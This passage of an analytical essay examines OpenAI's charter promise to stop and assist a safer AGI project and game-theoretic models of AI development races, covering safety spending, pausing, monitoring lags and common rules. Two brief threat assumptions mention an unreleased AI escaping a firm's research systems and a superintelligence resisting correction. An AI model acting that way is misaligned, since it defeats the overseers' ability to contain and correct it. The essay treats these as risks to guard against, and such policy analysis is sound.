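The conditions give the two states a little power over the promise. Disputes under the California agreement go to a San Francisco court, and the only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a rival can't use the agreement to demand help. Not For Private Gain also observed that OpenAI would have to put the clause in the company's certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and it hadn't. A state could probably object if OpenAI abandoned the charter, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because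 OpenAI defines the terms.

The people who would have to keep the promise have reasons to continue competing. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's shares in the company were worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this bonus could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needs caution.

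Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had met no resistance. But OpenAI would give up far less by delaying a model than by leaving the race.

He was testifying in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. The case might have clarified how far OpenAI's founding promises bind it, but according to Krishnamurthy's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, the jury found for OpenAI in May because Musk had sued too late.

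OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Directors who must follow the mission therefore depend more on the charter to work out what the mission requires for safety.

### Had the condition already been met?

A March 2026 essay, listed on the developer news site daily.dev as *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, argued that the promise already applied because another developer was close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. It cited Altman's recent predictions, which put AGI about two years away, and rankings that placed OpenAI's flagship models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

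This argument uses Altman's words fairly, but it doesn't quite prove its point. Someone can predict that AGI will arrive in two years without thinking that Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building it by then. Rankings compare only released models, and the lead can change within months. Neither the prediction nor the rankings show that Anthropic or Google is careful enough to qualify under the charter.

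By the autumn, forecasts had shortened and the timing looked more convincing, but it was no clearer who would reach AGI first. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios. If they were right, OpenAI had no project ahead of it to assist. In November, Anthropic took the lead on one independent index. OpenAI's promise assumed a race with a clear leader, but OpenAI can always believe it is about to win when the race is this close.

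### The principles of 2026

On April 26, 2026, Altman published five new principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the promise to stop and assist. Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) describes a broader shift, from the long-term risks of AGI to the effects AI already has on work, education and government.

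The nearest replacement for the 2018 promise is a sentence about collaboration. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under this principle OpenAI might have to wait before carrying on, whereas in 2018 it had promised to give up its own attempt to build AGI.

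Altman gave no reason for the omission, although in the same document he promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". His general explanation was that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world and must revise its positions as it learns. Other developers, including Anthropic, have also revised their promises.

Altman could have made a good argument against the clause. If every careful developer stops and helps the leader, one company ends up with AGI and no serious competitor, which is the concentration of power he wants to avoid. In their November statement, he and Brockman called for companies to keep competing under shared safety standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, each developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing the next capability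 threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind by waiting. Altman and Brockman noted that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a disadvantage against competitors.

A common rule of this kind suits a close race between several companies better than a promise by one of them to drop out. But it needs the agreement of rivals or governments, whereas OpenAI could have kept its 2018 promise largely by itself, at least the part about no longer competing. OpenAI could also have supported shared standards while keeping that promise, so the case for shared standards doesn't explain why it would drop the promise.

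OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the promise. The clause was still on its charter page on August 16, 2026, nearly four months after Altman published the new principles. But in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named only the five new principles as the guide to its work. The company therefore has two sets of principles, and it agreed with two states to use the set that contains the promise.

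In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to stopping and assisting, and to describe how it had prepared. The campaigners wanted the answer in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the California agreement requires and which was due around the end of October. By early December, OpenAI didn't appear to have published the report or answered the question.

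## What do simple models of a race predict about safety?

A developer in a race can choose how careful to be, for example by testing a model for a day, a month or a year. Several researchers have modelled races in which developers make this choice. In the simplest of these models, everyone chooses once and nobody can react to what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from.

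### Capability minus safety

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins and is the only one to build an AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

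Taking full precautions lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, the average gap in ability between two teams is over three points, and skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats one that takes full precautions, whatever their abilities.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

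Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

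1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting another team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
2. If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now less likely to work by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore

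*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams take complete precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams grows because a team that will probably lose has little success of its own to protect.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, safety is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so the risk of disaster is zero. This is the lowest value of *μ* that brings the risk to zero. If *μ* were 1, safety would drop to a half and the risk would be 50%.

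### Why information can make a race more dangerous

Suppose instead that each team in this example knows its own capability but not the other's. A strong team is more careful because it expects to win and a disaster would spoil that success, while a weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose otherwise. Balancing the gain and loss as before gives *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *c*/2. The stronger team still wins. The higher of two capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

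If everyone knows everything, the result depends on the leader's lead over the team in second place, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so the most it can get from winning is just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to

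*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. This formalizes the claim that a lead allows a developer to be safer.

The risk in the example rises to 42%. In a quarter of races the leader is at least one point ahead and takes complete precautions, but in the rest the risk averages about 56%. The average lead is two-thirds of a point, so the risk would be 33%, as before, if every increase in the lead reduced it equally. But increases beyond one point don't reduce the risk any further, so long leads can't make up for short ones. A lead of 1.9 is no safer than a lead of 1, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk.

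Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) showed that the danger of public information depends on how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. In the original model, a team with even the smallest lead is certain to win, so two teams that discover they are level have a strong incentive to cut corners. Real races also involve luck. If a small lead only slightly improves a team's chances, cutting corners gains it less, and teams that discover they are far apart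 compete less. Public information can then be safer than private information.

This seems right to me for most technologies, but AI may be moving in the other direction, because a small lead matters more once models help to build their successors. The leading companies are also close in capability, and Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the highest risk when competitors are close.

### How long a lead does a careful developer need?

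The formula Δ/*e* is easier to apply when the lead is measured in months. If complete precautions take six months, a leader three months ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 can take half of them. If the rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader can take all of them.

The leader's need to hurry depends on its rival's enmity rather than its own. Even a leader willing to let the other company win has to hurry if that company can't bear to lose to it. A developer whose strategy is to win therefore needs to be fast and also a winner its rivals can accept. If it talks about controlling what everyone else may build, it needs a longer lead to be equally safe.

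Lower enmity reduces the risk considerably. In the two-team example, halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk from 33% to 19% when capabilities are private, and from 42% to 23% when they are public. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A believable promise to help a rival finish, like OpenAI's, would have the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study another promise, that the winner will share its profits.

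A lead might not protect anyone if the follower is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states deciding when to deploy risky technology, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable follower holds back unless it catches up, but a capable follower that strongly fears the leader's victory has more reason to take risks while behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a losing team can't cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let losers cause some of the risk, the race became more dangerous, because losers tend to have taken fewer precautions and each team is tempted to rely on everyone else's. A winner that can't stop the other projects is therefore still at risk from them.

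### More competitors

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Keeping enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any capability** | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| **Everyone knows everything** | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when ability matters much more than corner-cutting and capabilities are private. At *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

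*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts more of the pool to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

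A calculation much simpler than theirs shows why. Suppose the industry spends 50 units on speed, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. With two equal firms, each spends 25. If one of them moves a unit from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to about 51%. With five firms, each spends 10, and the same move raises its chance from 20% to about 21.6%. The gain is larger because rivals start with 80% of the chance of winning instead of 50%, so the firm has more to take from them. A firm also loses less by giving up the unit of safety when there are five, because its own safety matters only if it wins, and it wins a fifth of the time instead of half.

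Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for the firms, yet they still race. They do so because a disaster harms every firm, including those that stayed out. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of costing every firm 100 and a 30% chance of paying the winner 200 and the others nothing. The winner's expected payoff is −10, and every other firm's is −70. All of them would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave each with 0, but if the others are going ahead, each would rather be the winner.

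Dziuda gave this reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. They think it helps explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It may also explain why some of them ask for a common rule. I find this more convincing than the idea that the warnings are all marketing.

Other researchers have found similar traps. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can despite expecting to lose by it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a slightly more hopeful result. It models two countries, one ahead of the other, that each choose whether to pause or race. In some cases racing is the only stable outcome, even if both countries think it will probably end in ruin. But if they fear catastrophe enough,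 one will pause while the other continues. The number of competitors matters, because one pause removes more of the danger when there are two competitors than when there are ten.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect of adding labs to a race. In the model, each lab decides once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. With two labs, each spends 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each spends 50% and the chance is 75%. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95% and the chance is 81%. Gan borrowed the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose other values to make three labs race at the scenario's pace. The levels of risk are therefore not forecasts, and the comparison between two, three and four labs is more informative. He also tried a version in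 which each additional lab adds its own danger, instead of the labs sharing a fixed amount. Individual labs could then slow down as more joined, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the three labs didn't speed up. But the lower danger leads them to put 61% of their computing power into racing instead of 50%, so the risk falls only to 66%. A developer that shares its safety discoveries with everyone still makes the race safer in this model, but its rivals use part of the benefit to go faster.

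These results count against joining a race to win it, because an entrant adds a competitor whether or not it wins. They give more support to Hassabis's original hope for a single project, which would mean fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they have enough for safety as well as speed, but makes it more dangerous when there are many. None of these models accounts for the danger of one company having too much power, so they can't determine how few developers there should be.

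### Launching too early, and waiting for someone else

A developer also has to decide when to release what it has built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two identical firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can launch its product now, or test it first and perhaps launch later. A firm that launches an unsafe product pays for part of the damage and then withdraws the product. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market after the rival launches.

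Suppose that tests catch every unsafe product, both products share the same flaws, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market. A safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs 100 in liability when launched. If both firms launch together, they split the market and the costs. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give each firm these expected profits:

| Chance the product is unsafe | If the rival waits: launch / wait | If the rival launches: launch / wait | Result |
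|---|---|---|---|
| **52%** | 34 / 24 | 22 / 10 | Both launch |
| **60%** | 12 / 20 | 10 / 8 | Both launch or both wait |
| **70%** | −16 / 15 | −5 / 6 | Both wait |

At 52%, each firm does better by launching whatever the other does, although each would earn slightly more if both waited (24 instead of 22). Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. At 60%, a firm launches only if it expects its rival to launch. Two firms that trust each other to wait earn 20 each instead of 10. The researchers attribute this case to fear of missing out. At 70%, the product is so risky that competition does no harm.

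Two competing firms are more likely to launch too early when an early launch is worth more or when their products are more alike. If the products share flaws, a firm whose product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe as well, so it gains more from getting ahead. Frontier models have much in common, and customers may find it hard to switch companies once an AI agent has learned how they work. A company that tries to win by locking customers in therefore gives its rivals a stronger reason to launch before their products are ready.

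Liability can have the opposite effect. If a firm had to pay 200 instead of 100 for an unsafe launch, both firms would wait in all three rows of the table.

When tests are less reliable, firms may wait for a different reason, which is to learn from a rival's launch. If the products share the same flaws, one firm's launch shows the other whether its own product is safe. Suppose tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe products, an early firm keeps 60% of the market, and there is a 62% chance that the products are unsafe. A firm that launches alone can expect to lose about 1, while its rival learns from the launch and can expect to gain about 15. So both wait and earn only about 5 each, even though each would earn 7 if they launched together.

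Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for the firms' profits. When the possible damage to society is very large and the later period doesn't count for much more than the earlier one, they find that the public is better off if nobody launches early. In that situation, a firm that waits to learn from its rival's experience benefits the public, whatever its reasons.

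The model fits ordinary product failures better than a loss of control, because it assumes the firm can withdraw a dangerous product and limit the damage to one period. Nobody could count on withdrawing a superintelligence that resisted correction. The model's narrower lesson for a developer trying to win is that launching first takes customers from followers but also gives them information, so a leader may be unable to keep what it learns from its mistakes to itself.

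### What if one developer cares more?

All of these models assume that the competitors want the same things. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team's safety depends on its capability, its rivals and what it knows, so a conscientious founder would behave exactly like any other. This assumption excludes the main premise of the winning strategy, that some developers are more careful than others. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real companies differ, and give Anthropic as an example.

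The version with public capabilities can be extended to include a careful developer. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and the leader is 0.2 points ahead. An ordinary leader sets its safety at 0.2 and wins, with an 80% risk of disaster. Now suppose the leader will take complete precautions whatever happens, and its rival knows this. The rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the careful developer loses, but the risk of disaster falls to about 20%.

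With a lead of 0.8, these two risks swap. An ordinary leader wins with a 20% risk of disaster, while a leader that insists on complete precautions loses to a rival with an 80% risk. A long lead is therefore worth defending, but a developer with a short lead may do more good by taking complete precautions and letting the other team pass.

However, this holds only if the race has just two teams. If a third team is 0.1 points behind the second and the leader lets them pass, the second team has to reduce its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead of the third. The risk is then 90%, higher than if the leader had raced. With three American companies close together at the end of 2026, a careful leader can't assume that its restraint would make the winner careful too.

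The models also leave developers little room to influence the race. They fix enmity, the value of being early and the cost of precautions before anyone chooses, although a company following the market-shaping strategy is trying to change these. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to including influence. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety leads its rivals to slow down as well. But in Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab gets. If the prize is small, they speed up, and at his main settings they don't respond. Whether rivals would slow down or speed up therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

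Developers in these models also can't change their plans, the way a real developer could if it saw a frightening test result or noticed that a rival had paused. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a race with a single choice leaves out what firms can observe about each other and how they might coordinate over time.

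## When would profit-seeking rivals slow down by themselves?

A developer that can watch its rivals and change speed can slow down for as long as they do, a option that one-shot models rule out. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why an agreement would be hard to get if everyone wants to slow down together.

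Their later work finds that purely selfish firms can sometimes slow down without any agreement. The economist Li Gan reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a different model. Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer can catch a cheating rival in time to respond.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger can grow as that firm rises further above the threshold. A disaster permanently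 ends both firms' profits.

Until then, each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*, which is smaller than *α*. Two firms racing side by side therefore see their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If they move along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they are safe. Pacing costs them the difference in growth and saves them from the danger. If the danger above the threshold is a constant rate *λ*, pacing pays a tied pair at least as much as racing when

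*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If the danger rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40%, a year of its rival's progress lowers them at 30%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Profits then grow 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace themselves, so pacing is more profitable if the danger is above 5% a year. If the danger is 10% a year and firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits to each firm, and racing is worth 6.7.

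In this version, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Each can therefore keep the other pacing by pacing itself and threatening to race forever after any breach. A firm that cheats gets no useful head start, so it ends up with the 6.7 it would get from an ordinary race.

The results fall into three regions:

1. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 5% a year in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie is not.
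2. If it is between this value and (1 − *g*)*α*, or 5% to 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
3. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

The upper limit comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. The leader can't prevent its rival's progress, so it weighs the danger only against the growth it would itself give up. Moving along the threshold removes the danger until the rival catches up, and sacrifices growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If the danger is above 20% a year, even this temporary safety is worth the lost growth.

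In the middle region, whether restraint is more profitable than racing depends on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh, using different numbers, give the example of a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly on the threshold. Racing is worth 0.345 to it, measured against its starting profits. If it slows down until the rival draws level and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing instead, their formulas give 0.370. Compared with racing, restraint therefore leaves the firm about 1.5% worse off if the rival keeps racing and 7% better off if the rival reciprocates.

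These encouraging results assume that safety is not too far behind. Suppose two tied firms in the first example are already above the threshold, with a danger of 10% a year. They will pause if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they race, because while they wait they still face the danger and get no growth. Companies whose models are already far ahead of safety could therefore keep racing, even when the danger is high enough to support pacing if safety were closer behind.

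Rapid industry growth also makes pacing harder. If racing together made profits grow 40% a year instead of 10%, the danger would have to exceed 20% a year before pacing became more profitable than racing (the model also requires firms to discount the future faster than profits grow). These limits reflect only the firms' own losses. A company that also cared about everyone else would slow down at a lower level of danger.

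### What rivals can't see

Developers don't see one another's progress immediately, since they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals learn about the model only when it is deployed. A firm can then cheat undetected during the lag and build a lead that its rival never closes.

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the first example, it survives lags of up to 3.3 years if the danger is 10% a year, but only up to about eight months if the danger is 6%. Below 5% it fails whatever the lag, and above 20% it can survive any lag. Racing remains a possible outcome at every lag.

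Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company and track its progress. This would help only if competitors saw the information, and Anthropic removed most of the informative evidence from METR's published report. Their model also assumes that an AI creates danger only after it is deployed. If an unreleased AI could escape from a firm's research systems, the firm would have more reason not to cheat, but its rivals might not find out that it had cheated until a disaster happened.

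*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than from having it. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop sees its profits shrink while its rival advances and the danger continues, so each would rather stop second. If they learn slowly enough, one equilibrium is for both to race until disaster strikes.

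Better monitoring can even make things worse when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. If a firm stops first, faster news shortens the time it spends exposed. But if both firms plan to stop on the same day, faster news makes it less risky for each to carry on until it has seen the other stop. In a worked example, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that give each other only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If time is measured in years, the example assumes a 63% chance of disaster in each year of development, which is why firms with so little trust would consider stopping at all. They can stop together if the average detection delay is somewhat longer than 2.3 years. If the delay is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

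### How much danger is a month worth?

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it.

In Gan's model, three labs go through a takeoff period that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its computing power for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes every later model less dangerous, so a lab that finishes the takeoff later usually does so more safely. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the business of all three. If they avoid one, a single lab wins a commercial prize, and each lab also keeps a business worth a third of the prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival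 by 2.5.

A lab that gets there a month earlier gains in two ways. Having the money sooner is worth 0.25%, and the better odds of winning the prize are worth 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. Against this gain, the lab counts only the danger to its own business, which is a third of the loss its speed causes the three labs together. The month of delay must therefore remove three times as much danger, about 8.3%, before the lab accepts it. Gan calls this the hurdle and splits it into three parts:

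- 0.25% for the cost of waiting for money, which any sensible plan would count.
- 0.50% because the lab ignores the danger to the other two labs.
- 7.5% for the contest over the prize.

Under a common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25%. The labs then take into account all the danger they pose to one another, and speed no longer affects who wins because they all move at the same pace.

These percentages measure accumulated danger, which differs from the probability of catastrophe when the danger is large. If the labs face a 75% risk, a racing lab will refuse to wait another month unless a month's delay by the whole industry would lower that risk to about 73%. Under a rule shared by all the labs, they would accept the delay if it lowered the risk to 74.94%.

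The difference in hurdles leads to very different outcomes:

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

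These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% both come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

The common rule's 69 months also depend on Gan's generous assumption that computing power doubles every six months, however slowly the labs go. By the end, the labs have about 2,900 times the computing power they started with, and 0.06% of that is more than their entire original supply. Someone would have to finance nearly six years of such growth while capabilities advanced slowly. The last row may be more useful for policy, since a country worried about foreign rivals is unlikely to accept a delay of four years. A one-year delay removes 28 of the 69 percentage points that the full common rule removes.

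### If only one lab holds back

Gan also works out what happens when one of the three labs restrains itself and the other two respond in their own interest:

| Restrained lab's research share | The other labs' research share | Risk if only one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
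| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

So a lab that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own slowdown, which nearly removes one of the three sources of danger. If the other two labs had ignored the slowdown and stayed at 50%, the risk would still have dropped to about 61%. Their response lowers it by only about four more points.

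Smaller acts of restraint slow the other labs only if the prize is large enough. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business that every surviving lab keeps. With four it must be worth more than eight times as much, and with five, more than fifteen times. At Gan's main settings the prize is worth exactly three times that business, which is not quite enough with three labs.

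When one lab slows down, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win, which has two opposing effects. As a rival's chance of winning rises toward one half, an extra month's head start adds more to that chance, which encourages the rival to speed up. But a rival that is more likely to win also has more to lose from a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. A larger prize strengthens the second effect.

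Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about credible commitments to go slower. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such commitments can leave everyone in the race better off. At Gan's main settings, a large enough commitment also slows the rivals, but far too little to replace a common rule.

### Audits and open publication

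In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast labs can develop AI and each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

Audits could still reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by putting all the remaining 75% into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%, but even 54% is slightly better than the 57% achieved when one lab nearly stops. Audits would therefore be valuable if they really led every lab to make this increase. The accord doesn't require any such share, and the model doesn't measure how well audits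 work.

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ on whether progress in safety slows a race. In Gan's, better safety research makes developers race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the research's benefit in the cases he tried. In Fudenberg and Koh's, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Gan's model better fits safety research that only makes each AI model somewhat less dangerous. If developers trust a safety standard that sets how far they can go, better research gives them a reason to stay within it.

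In Gan's most surprising result, labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every capability discovery immediately. No lab could then get ahead by moving faster. Each lab's research would also move all three labs forward, so it would have a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the danger. A lab weighing earlier arrival against greater danger would therefore choose the same pace as the industry would as a whole.

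Publication is unlikely to work this well in practice. A lab that delays publishing by a few months gets a head start, and any research it keeps secret restores part of the contest. Foreign competitors can read the discoveries too. The only catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, so the model leaves out criminals who could use published methods to build a dangerous system. And each lab would gain by reading its rivals' work while hiding its own, so somebody would have to enforce the arrangement.

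### How much depends on Gan's inputs?

The contest makes up 7.5 of the 8.3 points in the racing hurdle partly because of how Gan built the model. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, worked out how large a hurdle would explain this, and attributed to the contest whatever the hurdle's other two parts couldn't account for. The 7.5 points therefore show how strong the contest must be if the rest of the model is right, and are not a measurement of commercial pressure.

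Changing only the strength of the contest has a large effect. If the contest is half as strong, labs spend 8% on capability research, the takeoff lasts 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it is twice as strong, they spend the maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%.

Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first count all the danger they cause, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The effects of the contest and the ignored danger multiply, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. It therefore makes little sense to divide the extra risk precisely between them.

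A lower level of danger changes the results more. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, labs in the model would race even without a contest. They would put more than half their computing power into research just to get the money sooner, because they ignore the danger to one another. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though the survey questions aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff. At those levels, a common rule would still slow the labs down, but making the market less competitive would do little.

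A longer takeoff can also lead labs to slow down. If the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months at the assumed research share and the contest is as strong as before, labs raise their research share to the 95% maximum. If it would last 36 months, they choose a research share of 33%, and the risk falls to 66%.

The results in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) depend most on the assumption that time makes AI safer. The AI Futures Project judged that a government cap on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would cut the overall risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would do the same, and uses that to calculate how productive safety research is. If the research is only three-quarters as productive as that, the racing labs reach their maximum speed and an 89% risk. If it achieved nothing, delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous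 models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

The comparison between racing and a common rule is more reliable than any of the individual numbers. In every case in Gan's tables, the risk is 10% or less under a common rule with no deadline, and between 25% and 89% when the labs race.

### Would a voluntary slowdown hold?

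Gan says a slowdown wouldn't hold without outside enforcement. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25% in danger avoided, far below the 8.3% a racing lab would need to justify waiting, so each lab would want to speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that a slowdown can hold without outside enforcement.

This is less of a contradiction than it looks. Gan's labs choose their research shares once and can't punish a cheat, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. Gan's own payoff formula shows how much that matters. Take the business that every surviving lab keeps as one unit:

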